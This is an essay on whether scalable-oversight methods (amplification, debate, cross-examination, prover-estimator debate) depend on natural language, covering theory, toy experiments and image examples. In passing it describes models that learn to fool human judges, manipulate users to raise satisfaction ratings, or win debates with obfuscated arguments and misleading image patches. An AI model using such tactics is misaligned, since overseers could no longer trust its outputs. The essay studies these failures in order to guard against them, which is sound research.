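# Do Amplification and Debate Need Language Models? Oversight of Agents Trained on Text, Images and Motor Control

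## Amplification, debate and three ways they could depend on language

Amplification and debate are methods for training AI systems to do work that people cannot check unaided. Researchers at OpenAI published papers on both in 2018. The methods belong to scalable oversight, the field that studies how a weaker supervisor can judge or train a more capable system. In amplification, a person works through a hard problem with help from copies of the system being trained, and the system then learns from the result. In debate, two systems argue against each other and a judge decides which gave the more truthful and useful information.

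Most accounts of amplification and debate describe systems that answer questions in words. Many AI systems do other things, such as labelling pictures, playing board games or moving robot arms, and it is not obvious how much of each method applies to them.

### Why people need help with oversight

A machine learning system needs a training signal, which indicates whether its output was good. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by how hard it is for a person to supply that signal. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image or picking up a block with a robotic gripper, and the system learns by copying. Other tasks are beyond the person's own ability, but the person can still recognise a good performance. In their example, few people could work out by hand the motor commands for a robot to do a backflip, but anyone can watch two attempts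 and say which was better.

Watching does not help with some tasks, because the behaviour may be too complicated to follow or an answer may contain a mistake too subtle for the person to notice. Developers could train a second system to point out mistakes, but the person may not be able to tell whether an alleged mistake is real, and the criticism may also be flawed.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes some of these tasks as "beyond human scale", including setting economic policy, advancing science and managing the security of a large computer network. A person could wait and see how an economic policy turned out, but a system that gets one piece of feedback every few years will learn very slowly. Developers therefore tend to use a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and usually correlates with what they want.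 User satisfaction ratings are a typical proxy for benefit to society. A system that optimizes the ratings hard enough may manipulate users into giving high scores.

This problem comes from the limits of the human supervisor, so it is not specific to language. Two of the examples above involve a robot.

### Amplification

Christiano and his co-authors respond by strengthening the supervisor. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which the human H answers a question with access to the model M. In the 2018 version, H breaks the question into subquestions, copies of M answer them, and H combines the answers. For example, to find the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, H asks about parts of it and never has to read the whole document. The copies of M may in turn face questions about smaller parts, until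 each question depends on an isolated fact.

Amp(M) is slow because every answer takes several calls to the model and some human effort. The next step is distillation, in which developers train M to produce Amp(M)'s answers in a single call. They then put the improved M back inside Amp(M) and repeat.

At the start M answers at random, so Amp(M) is only as good as H alone. M first learns to answer the easy questions that H can answer unaided. H can then use M's answers to handle slightly harder questions, and M learns to answer these too. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate H's part of the work, which is choosing subquestions and combining the replies. If all goes well, M ends up approximating what a very large team of copies of H would say. M need not reach its answers the way the team would, because it is trained only on the final answers and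 not on the subquestions.

The method assumes that people can break the questions they care about into easier ones. It also requires training M on a wide enough range of questions to cover the subquestions H will ask.

Hubinger distinguishes several versions by the signal that passes from Amp(M) to M:

- In *imitative amplification*, M learns to reproduce the output of Amp(M). The human and the model together have to produce an example of the right answer.
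- In *approval-based amplification*, M produces the output and Amp(M) scores it. M learns to get high scores, one output at a time.
- In *recursive reward modelling*, which Hubinger takes from work at DeepMind, Amp(M) gives feedback on behaviour, a separate reward model learns to predict that feedback, and M learns to maximise the predicted reward. The reward can cover a long sequence of steps.

The choice affects both safety and cost. Evaluating work is usually easier than producing it, so M may learn more from approval than from imitation. But a model that learns to win approval may also learn to fool the person who judges its work, with ideas that sound convincing but are worthless.

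One advantage of imitation is that its endpoint is fairly easy to describe. If M imitated Amp(M) perfectly, consulting M would be the same as consulting a human who could consult M, and that second M would be the same as another human with the same access, and so on without end. Paul Christiano named this unlimited tree of people HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". No real training run would reach it, since that would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time. Hubinger's case for the safety of imitative amplification is that HCH contains only humans, whose instructions developers can control. The corresponding trees for approval and reward modelling contain models that maximise something, and he finds it much harder to say what such a tree would do.

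HCH may still be unable to solve some problems. If a problem needs a flash of insight that delegation cannot reproduce, neither a tree of humans nor a model that imitates the tree will solve it.

### Debate

Debate starts from the same problem but sets two agents against each other. Irving and colleagues define the basic game as follows:

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
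3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent trains to win as often as possible.

The judge, a human or a model, makes the decision in step 4. Because human time is expensive, the authors suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most debates. After training, developers can stop the game after step 2 and take the answer.

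The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge did not know about the passport problem or the expedited service, but does not need a full list of every destination's merits, because the agents follow a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle. If both agents are strong players, the outcome is evidence about all the arguments they could have made, much as an amateur can learn something about which of two professionals is better by watching them play one game. In an idealised mathematical version of debate, this lets a weak judge settle questions far too hard for it to answer alone.

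Debate can work with real judges only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. "AI Safety via Debate" makes this its central claim and treats it as an empirical question whose answer could vary between settings. A judge may hold on to a false belief whatever the other side says, or may not understand the point that decides the argument.

Debate and amplification are closely related methods in which AI systems help a person with the smaller questions that a bigger question depends on. In amplification, separate copies of the model answer the smaller questions and have no stake in the overall result. In debate, the smaller questions come up as two agents argue, each defending a position.

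### What "needing language" could mean

The question of whether these methods need language runs together at least three claims.

The *medium claim* is that the agents must communicate in natural language. The medium is whatever they exchange with each other and with the judge, such as sentences, formal symbols, pixels, regions of an image or recorded movements. The *model claim* is that the agents must be language models, meaning neural networks that take in text and produce text. The *pretraining claim* is that developers must train the agents on a large body of human writing before amplification or debate begins.

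A scheme can need one of these without the others, or none of them. Irving and his co-authors treat a game of Go as a debate about the best opening move. Two copies of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, answer each other move by move, and a novice can judge the result by counting the score. This debate involves no natural language, language model or pretraining on text. A debating program that picked its statements from a fixed library of English sentences would communicate in natural language without being a language model. A robot controller might start as a network trained on text but output only joint movements, so only the pretraining claim could be true of it.

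The agent in the 2018 amplification experiments was a Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, but it learned from sequences of symbols and never saw human writing. Its success counts against the medium claim and the pretraining claim, at least for the simple problems it solved. Whether it also counts against the model claim depends on whether "language model" refers to a network's design or to its inputs and outputs.

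Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others. If an agent debates successfully with pixels, then debate can work without sentences, but the agent might still need background knowledge from reading to handle a medical or legal question. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues could replace the human with a short program in their toy problems, but they thought that imitating a real person's choice of subquestions might take a high-quality language model.

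### Hubinger's line between thinking and movement

In 2020 Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research organisation, took a position on how far amplification would reach. In his overview, he judged each proposal partly on safety and partly on whether anyone would have reason to use it, which he split into two questions. *Training competitiveness* is whether a developer with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train a system this way without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system could do the work people want advanced AI to do. A method can pass one test and fail the other. It might take few resources but produce a system of little use, or produce an excellent system but take more resources than any developer would commit.

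Hubinger discusses language under training competitiveness. Imitative amplification is practical only if a model can learn a great deal from each example it imitates. Hubinger thought it likely that imitating human language would be competitive for "highly-cognitive tasks such as general-purpose decision-making" but not for fine motor control. He argued that the weakness in motor control does not matter much if the main economic uses of advanced AI turn out to be cognitive. His examples of high-level decision-making elsewhere in the overview include AI research and automating the work of chief executives.

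Hubinger counts embedded images and videos as part of "language", so a model that reads diagrams or watches footage falls on the favourable side of his line. The line separates thinking from skilled movement, and the kind of input matters much less. His claim is also about imitation, where the human and the model together must produce an example of the right output, which is hard when the output is a stream of motor commands. Approval and reward modelling require only feedback, and in the backflip case people could give useful feedback on a movement they could not produce. Hubinger repeats the remark about fine motor control later in the overview, this time about amplification in general, but he offers no separate argument for the other versions. He presents the original claim as his opinion and cites no experiment for it.

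In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*, Hubinger said that a system trained through debate would only be able to solve "language problems", and he wondered whether answering questions would be enough in a competitive market.

The medium claim was never part of the original definition of the game. In the abstract of "AI Safety via Debate", the agents start from "a question or proposed action", and the paper discusses operating a robot as one extension. The paper does call natural-language debate the eventual goal, but it turns to images and board games first because the dialogue systems of 2018 were far from human performance.

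The two positions are compatible if they answer different questions. Irving and his co-authors described what a judge could in principle decide, and a judge can choose between two proposed actions as well as between two answers. Hubinger asked what a system would be good at after this kind of training. An agent might win every argument about where a robot's hand should go next and still be unable to move the hand there smoothly. It might also act too slowly or be too expensive to train. Two other proposals in Hubinger's overview combine amplification with reward from an environment, partly to overcome the limits of imitation.

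A later classification of the proposals in Hubinger's overview rates them on six axes. One of these, "language-based", is how far a proposal relies on natural language for interaction. The classification rates debate as heavily language-based, and amplification as heavily language-based in practice. A proposal to train a model purely on science, engineering and mathematics problems is near the other end. The axis covers only the medium claim, so a proposal could score low on it and still work only with agents trained on most of the text on the internet.

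That distinction matters for two kinds of model. A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and produces text. In a common design, one network converts a picture into a series of vectors, and a language model processes these alongside the vectors that represent words. A *vision-language-action model* also outputs robot actions, such as a change in the position of a gripper. Developers usually build one by training a vision-language model on recorded robot movements, so it typically starts with what that model learned from text. Such a system can combine text pretraining with motor control, a case that Hubinger's division between cognitive tasks and fine motor control does not directly cover.

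## What the two schemes require of the medium

Irving and colleagues define debate without restricting what a statement can be. But the judge has to pick a winner based on the statements, which limits which media will work.

A debater must be able to make a claim that its opponent can dispute. The opponent must then be able to point to the part that is wrong, which narrows the argument to a smaller claim. The last claim must be small enough for the judge to check, and the judge needs some evidence that the debaters cannot fake. For example, two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

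### What a weak judge can settle

The main theoretical argument for debate comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with H, a program that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. The debaters have unlimited computing power. How hard a question H can settle depends on the help it gets:

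- With no help, H can answer questions in the class *P*, which are those that a polynomial-time program can solve.
- If one agent proposes a solution and H checks it, H can settle questions in *NP*. For these questions, every "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time program can check. A very large sudoku grid may be hard to fill in, but a completed grid is easy to check.
- If two agents debate, H can settle any question in *PSPACE*. A program can answer these questions with a polynomial amount of memory, although it may take exponentially many steps.

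PSPACE contains NP. Most computer scientists believe it is much larger, although nobody has proved this. PSPACE includes finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and counting the prime numbers with up to *n* binary digits.

The proof treats a debate as a formula. When one agent proposes x, the question is whether there is an x that H accepts. When a second agent can reply with y, the question is whether there is an x that H accepts whatever y is. Each further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀), which gives

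∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

where q is the question. If the formula is true, the first agent, Alice, has a winning move at every turn whatever her opponent Bob does. If it is false, Bob can always win. By a standard theorem, every PSPACE problem has a formula of this kind with polynomially many turns, so optimal play in front of H gives the right answer.

The debaters can cover such a long computation in so few turns because each round halves the part in dispute. Suppose a program runs for 2ⁿ steps and Alice claims that it ends with "yes". She writes down what its memory contains halfway through. If her claim is false, there must be an error in the first half or the second, and Bob picks the half he disputes. Alice then writes down the memory at the midpoint of that half, and they continue. After *n* rounds they are arguing about a single step, which H can check. Each message is short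 enough to send because the program uses only a polynomial amount of memory.

No step of this argument uses natural language. H is a program, and the messages are strings of symbols. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) points out that the messages in its version of the model can be arbitrary strings. Only the judge's program enforces any structure in the debate.

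Irving and colleagues present the PSPACE result as an analogy. They do not expect trainable systems to solve every problem in PSPACE, and the theorem guarantees nothing about human judges. They take the result as a sign that, in theory, a judge's weakness need not limit what the agents can learn.

### Debating a million pixels

Halving also works on images. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a black-and-white image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has an even or odd number of black pixels. The judge does not have time to count all 1,048,576 pixels.

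Alice claims that the number is even and Bob claims that it is odd. Each then states the parity (even or odd) of the left half and of the right half. The two must match the debater's claim about the whole picture. Two evens or two odds make an even total, and one of each makes an odd total. Suppose the left half is even and the right half is odd, and Bob honestly says so. Alice can answer even and even, which contradicts Bob about the right half, or odd and odd, which contradicts him about the left. Because their totals differ, they must disagree about exactly one of the halves.

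They move to that half and cut it in two again. The disputed region shrinks to 524,288 pixels, then 262,144, and after 20 halvings it is a single pixel. One debater claims it is black, the other claims it is white, and the judge looks at the pixel to see who is right. Bob is right, because he has told the truth about every region. Alice had to lie about one of the two halves each time, though she could choose which.

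Formal claims about regions are enough for this debate, and English sentences would add nothing. If the debaters agree in advance how to cut the picture, each needs only two bits per round, one for each half.

Parity is easy to compute, since a simple program could count the pixels. Debate helps here by giving the judge much less to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this by the number of bits the judge must read from the input and the debate together. They prove that if an answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, which is 20 for this picture.

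A variant of the parity debate comes close to that minimum. Alice first writes down the parity of every region the halvings could reach. Bob then names one region whose parity does not follow from those of its halves. The judge reads the region's number (about 20 bits) and three parities. The paper extends this method to every problem in PSPACE, and the number of bits the judge reads grows only in proportion to log *n*.

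### Why "is this a dog?" has no such halving

The parity debate works because a known rule combines the answers for the two halves of the image into the answer for the whole, and because the debate ends in a question about one pixel, which the judge can settle by looking.

The question "Is this a dog?" has neither property. If the debaters cut a photograph down the middle, one half may show the dog's head and the other its back legs, or one half may show the whole dog and the other a sofa. No simple rule combines answers about the two halves into an answer about the whole picture. If the debaters keep cutting, they end up with a single brown pixel, which could as easily be part of the sofa as part of the dog.

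Alice and Bob could instead debate an image classifier's computation, which consists of many small calculations. Alice could write down the result of every calculation, Bob could name one that he disputes, and the judge could redo it. The judge would then know what the classifier outputs, but not whether the output is right. Nobody has a program that defines "dog", and people use human judgement as the standard.

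The debaters can also use words to narrow the dispute. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which the debaters can see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge cannot. Alice, who is honest, draws a small rectangle and claims that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob replies that the picture shows a dog in grass and that the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle. The dispute narrows until Alice can reveal one pixel that proves her point. But each step depends on knowing what eyes and grass look like, and no fixed rule could have produced the steps in advance.

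### What language adds

A formal protocol fixes the possible questions and moves before the debate starts. Natural language gives debaters more freedom in several ways:

- They can debate arbitrary questions. The parity game answers one question about a picture. In words, Irving and colleagues' agents could take up "Should we interview Eve?", given her résumé and links to her past work.
- They can make abstract claims. Coordinates can pick out a rectangle, but not "the photographs taken indoors". Even a debate about an average needs some way to specify subsets of the data that the judge understands.
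- They can rebut a claim with a new consideration. A debater in the parity game can only contradict the other side's numbers, whereas Alice's reply about the grass brings in a fact that nobody had mentioned.
- They can cross-examine each other, for example by asking what the opponent meant by a word.
- They can name a flaw as well as locate it. A debater can object that a study has no control group, or that a lemma does not follow from the theorem it cites.

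Language also lets a judge check some arguments about ideas they do not understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a long proof in category theory. If both sides agree that a certain object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, someone who knows none of these terms can conclude that the object is unique. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and they left open whether people can reliably make such checks without missing a hidden flaw.

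### What amplification needs

Amplification needs a medium that can carry subquestions a human can pose and answers the human can combine. In the parity problem, the human asks for the parity of each half and adds the results, and copies of the model handle each half the same way. These questions and answers don't have to be sentences. In theory, amplification can also reach PSPACE, because polynomial memory is enough to carry out a recursion of polynomial depth.

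In one respect, the human in amplification has a harder job than a debate judge, because the human has to think of the right subquestions, while in a debate the opponent looks for the weak point in an answer. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with their holiday example. If the judge can compare two places, a debate needs two turns, because Bob can beat any poor choice by naming a better one. Amplification has to compare places in pairs, then compare the winners, and so on, which takes ten levels for about a thousand places. Irving and colleagues note that amplification would not have this disadvantage if the system that asks the subquestions were trained to expose inconsistent answers.

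To use amplification on a dog photograph, a human might ask whether the animal has a muzzle and what its ears look like. The medium must be able to express those questions, and the replies must be in a form the human can use. A list of a thousand numbers from inside a neural network may contain the answer, but a person cannot combine such lists into a verdict. People also recognise dogs without knowing how they do it, so they may not know which subquestions would be enough. Hubinger notes that only the people who supply the training data need to be able to break problems down, and developers could train those people to do it.

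### Cross-examination

Language also lets a dishonest debater use one word in two senses, a problem the parity game does not have. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI who had run debates between people, described a case on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP in 2021. The debaters were arguing about how the water level changes when icebergs with different things inside them melt. One debater used "the iceberg" in a way that could mean either the ice alone or the ice plus an air bubble inside it. A judge who saw only one step of the argument could easily miss the conflict.

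Barnes and her colleagues addressed this problem with cross-examination. Developers save a copy of a debater from the moment it makes a statement and later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the question comes from, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. If it answers at random, asking it several times exposes the contradictions.

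Cross-examination does not itself require words. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines it as questioning independent copies of the debaters that cannot communicate with each other. In one of the paper's protocols, the debaters obtain random numbers from copies of each other and add them together, so that neither side can fix the result of a coin flip. Without this step, simple halving can fail when a computation involves chance, because a dishonest debater could choose "random" outcomes that look plausible one at a time but lead to an extremely unlikely result.

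The same paper credits Barnes and Paul Christiano with extending debate from PSPACE to *NEXP* in 2020 through cross-examination. NEXP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in exponential time. The proof may be too long for anyone to write down, but a debater could still answer questions about any line of it. Because separate copies of the debater have to give consistent answers, the debater has to stick to one version of the proof, and the opponent can point to a faulty line. This result, like the PSPACE result, assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

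### Flaws that neither debater can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose a number x is the product of two large primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. Bob can run a fast test that shows x is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice then divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor of x. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can find it, because they would have to factor x, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this being too hard.

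Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. The example uses only numbers and intervals, so vague language does not cause the problem. Barnes thought it could also arise in verbal debates about physics, where one side makes many confusing claims and the other knows something is wrong but not which claim. She told Filan that her team had not firmly established this by experiment. The parity game avoids the problem because both debaters can count the black pixels in any region, so the honest one always knows where the lie is.

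Doubly-efficient debate, the method in the 2023 paper, avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out every step of her work. Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

Some steps may call for human judgement. In the paper's example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine improves students' learning. To exclude a study, she has to judge that it has a clear flaw, and people may disagree. She therefore predicts the fraction of human raters who would see a flaw, say three-quarters. If Bob challenges her, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the actual fraction is close enough to her prediction.

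The proof assumes that a careful person could check the whole argument given enough time, that the debaters predict human judgements accurately, and that the final answer is not too sensitive to those judgements. If the probability of each judgement shifts slightly, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most K times as much, where K is a constant. Under these assumptions, the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the work, but it can still be very large. Even when K is 1, the protocol as published takes millions of samples of the disputed judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents single-agent protocols for similar problems, so competition may not be the only way to check this kind of work.

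Debaters who write out every step lose the main advantage of halving, which is that they never have to produce most of the argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to recover this advantage. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to find the flaw. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, states whether it is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim further. A human judges the last subclaim. If Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten and neither debater can find it, Bob gives each a one-in-ten chance of being false. Alice cannot show that any of these estimates is far off, so she gains very little.

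Bob can use low probabilities against honest arguments too. The protocol therefore guarantees an honest Alice a useful reward only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims barely change the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it worked, serious flaws in a few of them would not change what the majority found. A revision of the paper dated July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier definition of stability.

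Parity is a very unstable problem, because a mistake about either half reverses the answer for the whole. The error can double at every level. Over 20 halvings, the reward the theorem guarantees an honest Alice falls to about one two-millionth of a point, and developers might need around a million debates to get a useful training signal. Prover-estimator debate suits questions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, and parity is not that kind of question.

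### Do the assumptions hold for perception?

Some perceptual judgements seem to be stable. A photograph of a dog usually contains many clues that the animal is a dog, so a mistake about the tail is unlikely to change the answer. Other judgements may not be stable, since telling two similar breeds apart could depend on a single marking. None of these theoretical papers measures stability on images.

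The assumption that debaters can predict human judgements also looks reasonable for everyday objects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect this ability to come mainly from pretraining. For perceptual questions, debaters could learn it from photographs that people have labelled, so it does not obviously require a large body of text. But to predict opinions about flaws in caffeine studies, a system would probably need to read about research.

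The judge is a bigger concern. In the doubly-efficient model, a step can draw on observations from a camera or sensor, so the final check does not have to be verbal. The theory also allows for raters who disagree at random, but not for raters who are consistently wrong about some questions, which the paper lists as an open problem. A small patch of a photograph may mislead almost everyone, and a dishonest debater can choose which patch to show, as the dishonest agents could in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits.

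The most doubtful assumption is that perceptual judgements can be broken into steps a person could check. Irving and colleagues expect debate to work well when the pieces of evidence combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they are unsure about other cases. Barnes raised a related problem in her interview with Filan. A model may rely on a rule of thumb only because it worked throughout training. A debater could in principle defend the rule by stating how well it did on each half of the training data, and the opponent could challenge the claim about one half. But the model will not have kept a record of how the rule did on each example.

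Barnes illustrated one possible remedy with dog breeds. If every husky in the training photographs stands on snow, a classifier may learn to recognise snow. Under her proposal, called imitative generalisation, developers would search for written instructions that let people who know nothing about breeds label the training photographs correctly. These people would also judge whether the instructions were plausible, and would prefer "grey, fluffy and wolf-like" to "has snow in the background" even if both worked equally well on the training photographs. They could then use the instructions to label new photographs, and a model could learn from those labels.

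This would turn a perceptual skill into claims that people can read and dispute. Barnes did not think anyone had a practical version of it in 2021. She saw the main difficulty as finding a way to store the knowledge that is as easy to optimise as a neural network and that people can understand.

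## Amplification on symbolic and visual tasks

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five problems that involve no natural language. The agent M receives a *context*, a large collection of facts, and answers questions about it. A short program plays the part of the human H and splits each question into smaller ones. Amplification is harder to apply to pictures, mainly because it is less clear how to split questions about them.

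### Five problems made of symbols

The five tasks looked like this at full size. The last column gives the number of times the researchers consulted H during training.

| Task | Context | Question | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A rule σ that shuffles 64 items | Where does item x end up after k shuffles? | Do half the shuffles, then the other half, plus one more if k is odd | 7,000 |
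| Sequential assignments | 64 definitions such as x := f(y, z), and a table of values for f | What is the value of x? | Find y and z, then look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | A value of −1, 0 or 1 for every six-digit binary string | What do the values of all strings matching `0**1**` add up to? | Replace the first `*` with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | 64 points joined by 128 one-way links | How many links lie between x and y? | Find the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |
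| Union find | 64 points in eight separate trees, with one labelled point in each tree | What is the label in x's tree? | Find a point on the way to the label, and ask the same question about that point | 20,000 |

Wildcard search closely resembles counting black pixels by halving an image. The 64 six-digit binary strings could be the cells of an eight-by-eight grid. Each time H fixes a digit, it cuts the region in half, then adds the totals for the two halves.

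M reads and writes short strings of symbols. In the tasks with 64 points, each point has a two-letter name using the letters a to h, so "afch" means a link runs from point af to point ch. Questions use the same format. H can also return a question mark, which means the answers it received were inconsistent or inconclusive.

M receives the whole context at once. H never sees all of it but can ask *primitive questions* about single facts, such as where σ sends one item, and always gets the correct answer.

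### How the training worked

Suppose the question is where item x ends up after 13 shuffles. H asks M where x is after six shuffles, and M answers y. H then asks where y is after six more, and M answers z. Finally, H looks up where one shuffle sends z and gives that as its answer. M only has to answer questions about six shuffles to help with a question about 13.

Four processes run at the same time:

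1. H answers sampled questions with M's help in this way, and the system records each subquestion H chooses and each final answer it gives.
2. A second network, H′, learns to predict H's choices from these records.
3. H′ takes over H's role and answers many more questions with M's help.
4. M learns to give the answers from step 3 directly, without any subquestions.

H can work out two or three shuffles with lookups alone, so M learns those first. H then uses M's answers to work out four to seven shuffles, then eight to 15, and so on up to 63. M is always slightly less accurate than the combined system it imitates. Errors can also build up from level to level, because a correct answer at one level depends on several correct answers at the level below.

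To make this process manageable, the researchers started with problems of size 8 and raised the size whenever M reached 85% accuracy on its training questions. They also had M process each context once and then answer many questions about it, which made training roughly ten times faster.

In the shortest-path task, H finds the first step from x to y by comparing two suggestions, since it cannot simply split the question into parts with known answers. The first suggestion comes from M, and the second comes either from M again or from picking a random neighbour of x. If both are neighbours of x, H asks M for their distances to y and keeps the closer one. H's choice only has to be a little better than M's first guess, because M learns from that choice and makes better guesses in the next round.

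### The comparison with supervised learning

Amplification solved all five tasks with, at worst, a modest slowdown compared with ordinary supervised learning, in which M trains on the correct answers. It also needed about twice as much computation per question, because producing one training answer takes three to ten calls to the networks.

The two methods differed much more in how much outside information they needed. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H. M still trained on a very large number of answers, but M and H′ produced them. If H were a paid expert, a developer might be able to afford 24,000 queries but not tens of millions.

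Amplification did not beat supervised learning, and the researchers did not expect it to. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), describes the goal as matching supervised learning with less information. Developers who already have the correct answers have little reason to use amplification.

### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment shows that the medium and pretraining claims do not hold for amplification in general. It also rules out the model claim, unless "language model" covers any Transformer that produces symbols one at a time.

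Christiano and colleagues knew how to split every question before training began. They accept that they therefore did not test whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks, or whether a network could learn the messier choices people would make. H never made a mistake, and its lookups were always correct. The researchers also chose the training questions so that every subquestion H might ask was reasonably likely to appear. In a realistic task, developers would have to work out which subquestions to include.

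OpenAI said it had not yet used a real human because doing so "introduces complications". *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) treats this as a serious obstacle because human task decomposition is hard to scale to complex tasks.

Christiano and colleagues argue for optimism using the example of two designs for a public transit system. H could ask separately about each design's usefulness, cost and risks. The question about usefulness could lead to questions about particular routes and groups of passengers. H would then weigh the answers, which involves value judgements as well as facts. Even an inefficient split gives M something to learn from if the answers help H do slightly better than M would alone. The argument therefore applies to images only if answers about parts of a picture add something to a single look at the whole.

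### A question about a medical scan

Suppose a hospital wants to train M to read chest CT scans. One scan might contain 400 cross-sections of 512 by 512 pixels, or about 105 million values. The hospital asks whether either lung contains a lump more than a centimetre wide.

H can cut the scan in half along each of its three dimensions and ask the same question about each of the eight resulting blocks. The answer for the whole scan is "yes" if the answer for any block is "yes". Copies of M can split the blocks in the same way. After four rounds there are 4,096 blocks, each roughly two centimetres across, and a person could inspect any one of them.

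This simple rule needs two changes. A lump on the border between two blocks may look like two pieces, each too small to count, so the blocks have to overlap. A bright patch may also be a blood vessel, so H has to ask whether it continues into the next block as a tube. H can handle both problems because a radiologist can anticipate them and say what to check.

Now suppose the hospital asks whether the lungs are healthy, and the patient has a disease that makes both lungs slightly hazy, especially towards the bottom. The haze in any single block could be normal, so all 4,096 answers might be "nothing clearly wrong", and H would conclude that the lungs are healthy. Someone looking at the whole scan might notice the pattern immediately.

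H could recover this pattern by asking for the average brightness of each block and comparing the top of the lungs with the bottom, but only if H knows that this comparison matters. If a radiologist recognises the disease from the overall look of the scan and cannot say which features indicate it, H has no subquestion to ask.

H could look at a smaller copy of the whole scan and then ask about details. This would probably reveal the haze, but it would miss a pattern made of fine details spread across both lungs, because shrinking the picture removes them.

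M does not have H's narrow view, at least if developers build it like the 2018 agent, which processed the full context. Christiano and colleagues thought M might learn to treat a problem as a whole even though H had split it up, and they considered this flexibility important. In the scan example, though, M learns to reproduce the answers that H and the copies of M reach together. If they call the hazy lungs healthy, training pushes M to do the same, even if its network could have learned to detect the disease.

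Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), uses the name "amplified oversight" for methods that reduce hard questions to ones people can supervise. The goal is feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the reasons behind the system's output. When the system interprets a scan, those reasons would have to include visual ones that nobody has put into words.

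### Meta-execution

Christiano's *meta-execution* is a way to organise amplification when the input is too large for anyone to view at once. The agents exchange messages, each containing text and pointers to other messages or agents. A large object, such as a scan, is represented as a tree of messages, and an agent sees only the few messages it has opened.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* illustrates pointers with multiplication. H wants to know 300 times 5019 but sends the numbers as pointers, so the next agent sees only "What is #1 * #2?" That agent can open #2 to see 5019. It can also pass #1 to another agent and ask whether it equals 1, without looking at the number itself. In the same way, H can summarise a book without having the whole text in view.

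An agent in meta-execution can take only a few actions. It can follow a pointer, create a new agent, send a message and read the reply, or finish by sending its own reply. For the scan, the top agent would see the question about lumps and a pointer to the images. It would open the pointer, find eight more pointers to the blocks, and send each one to a new agent with the same question.

Each action uses one unit of a budget, which might start at a billion. An agent that consults another must give it part of the budget, and an agent that runs out must reply immediately. Agents cannot change a message once it exists, so a pointer always leads to the same content. The system can even produce its final output by asking small questions. To produce a word, it can ask for the first character, then for that character's number in a standard code, and eventually whether the number is even or odd.

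Meta-execution solves the size problem, but it may make the problem of the hazy lungs worse because each agent sees only a small part of the input. People can often apply a skill only to the kind of input they learned it on. A translator can judge a whole sentence in context but may not be able to reconstruct that judgement from answers about single words. A radiologist's ability to recognise disease may likewise depend on seeing a whole lung.

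Christiano also considered letting the agents exchange compressed codes that people cannot read. In his first example, one network turns an image into a code, another turns the code back into an image, and a person judges whether the reconstruction is good. The person can also supervise changes to the code. If an agent is supposed to change a scene from winter to summer, the person compares the decoded images before and after the change.

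In this version the agents do not need sentences, but the person still needs a picture they can judge. Giving them one becomes difficult if developers repeat the compression. If each new code can stand for up to 1,000 simpler pieces, one code could unpack into a million after two rounds. Christiano thought it completely unclear whether the proposal was realistic.

### Imitative generalisation

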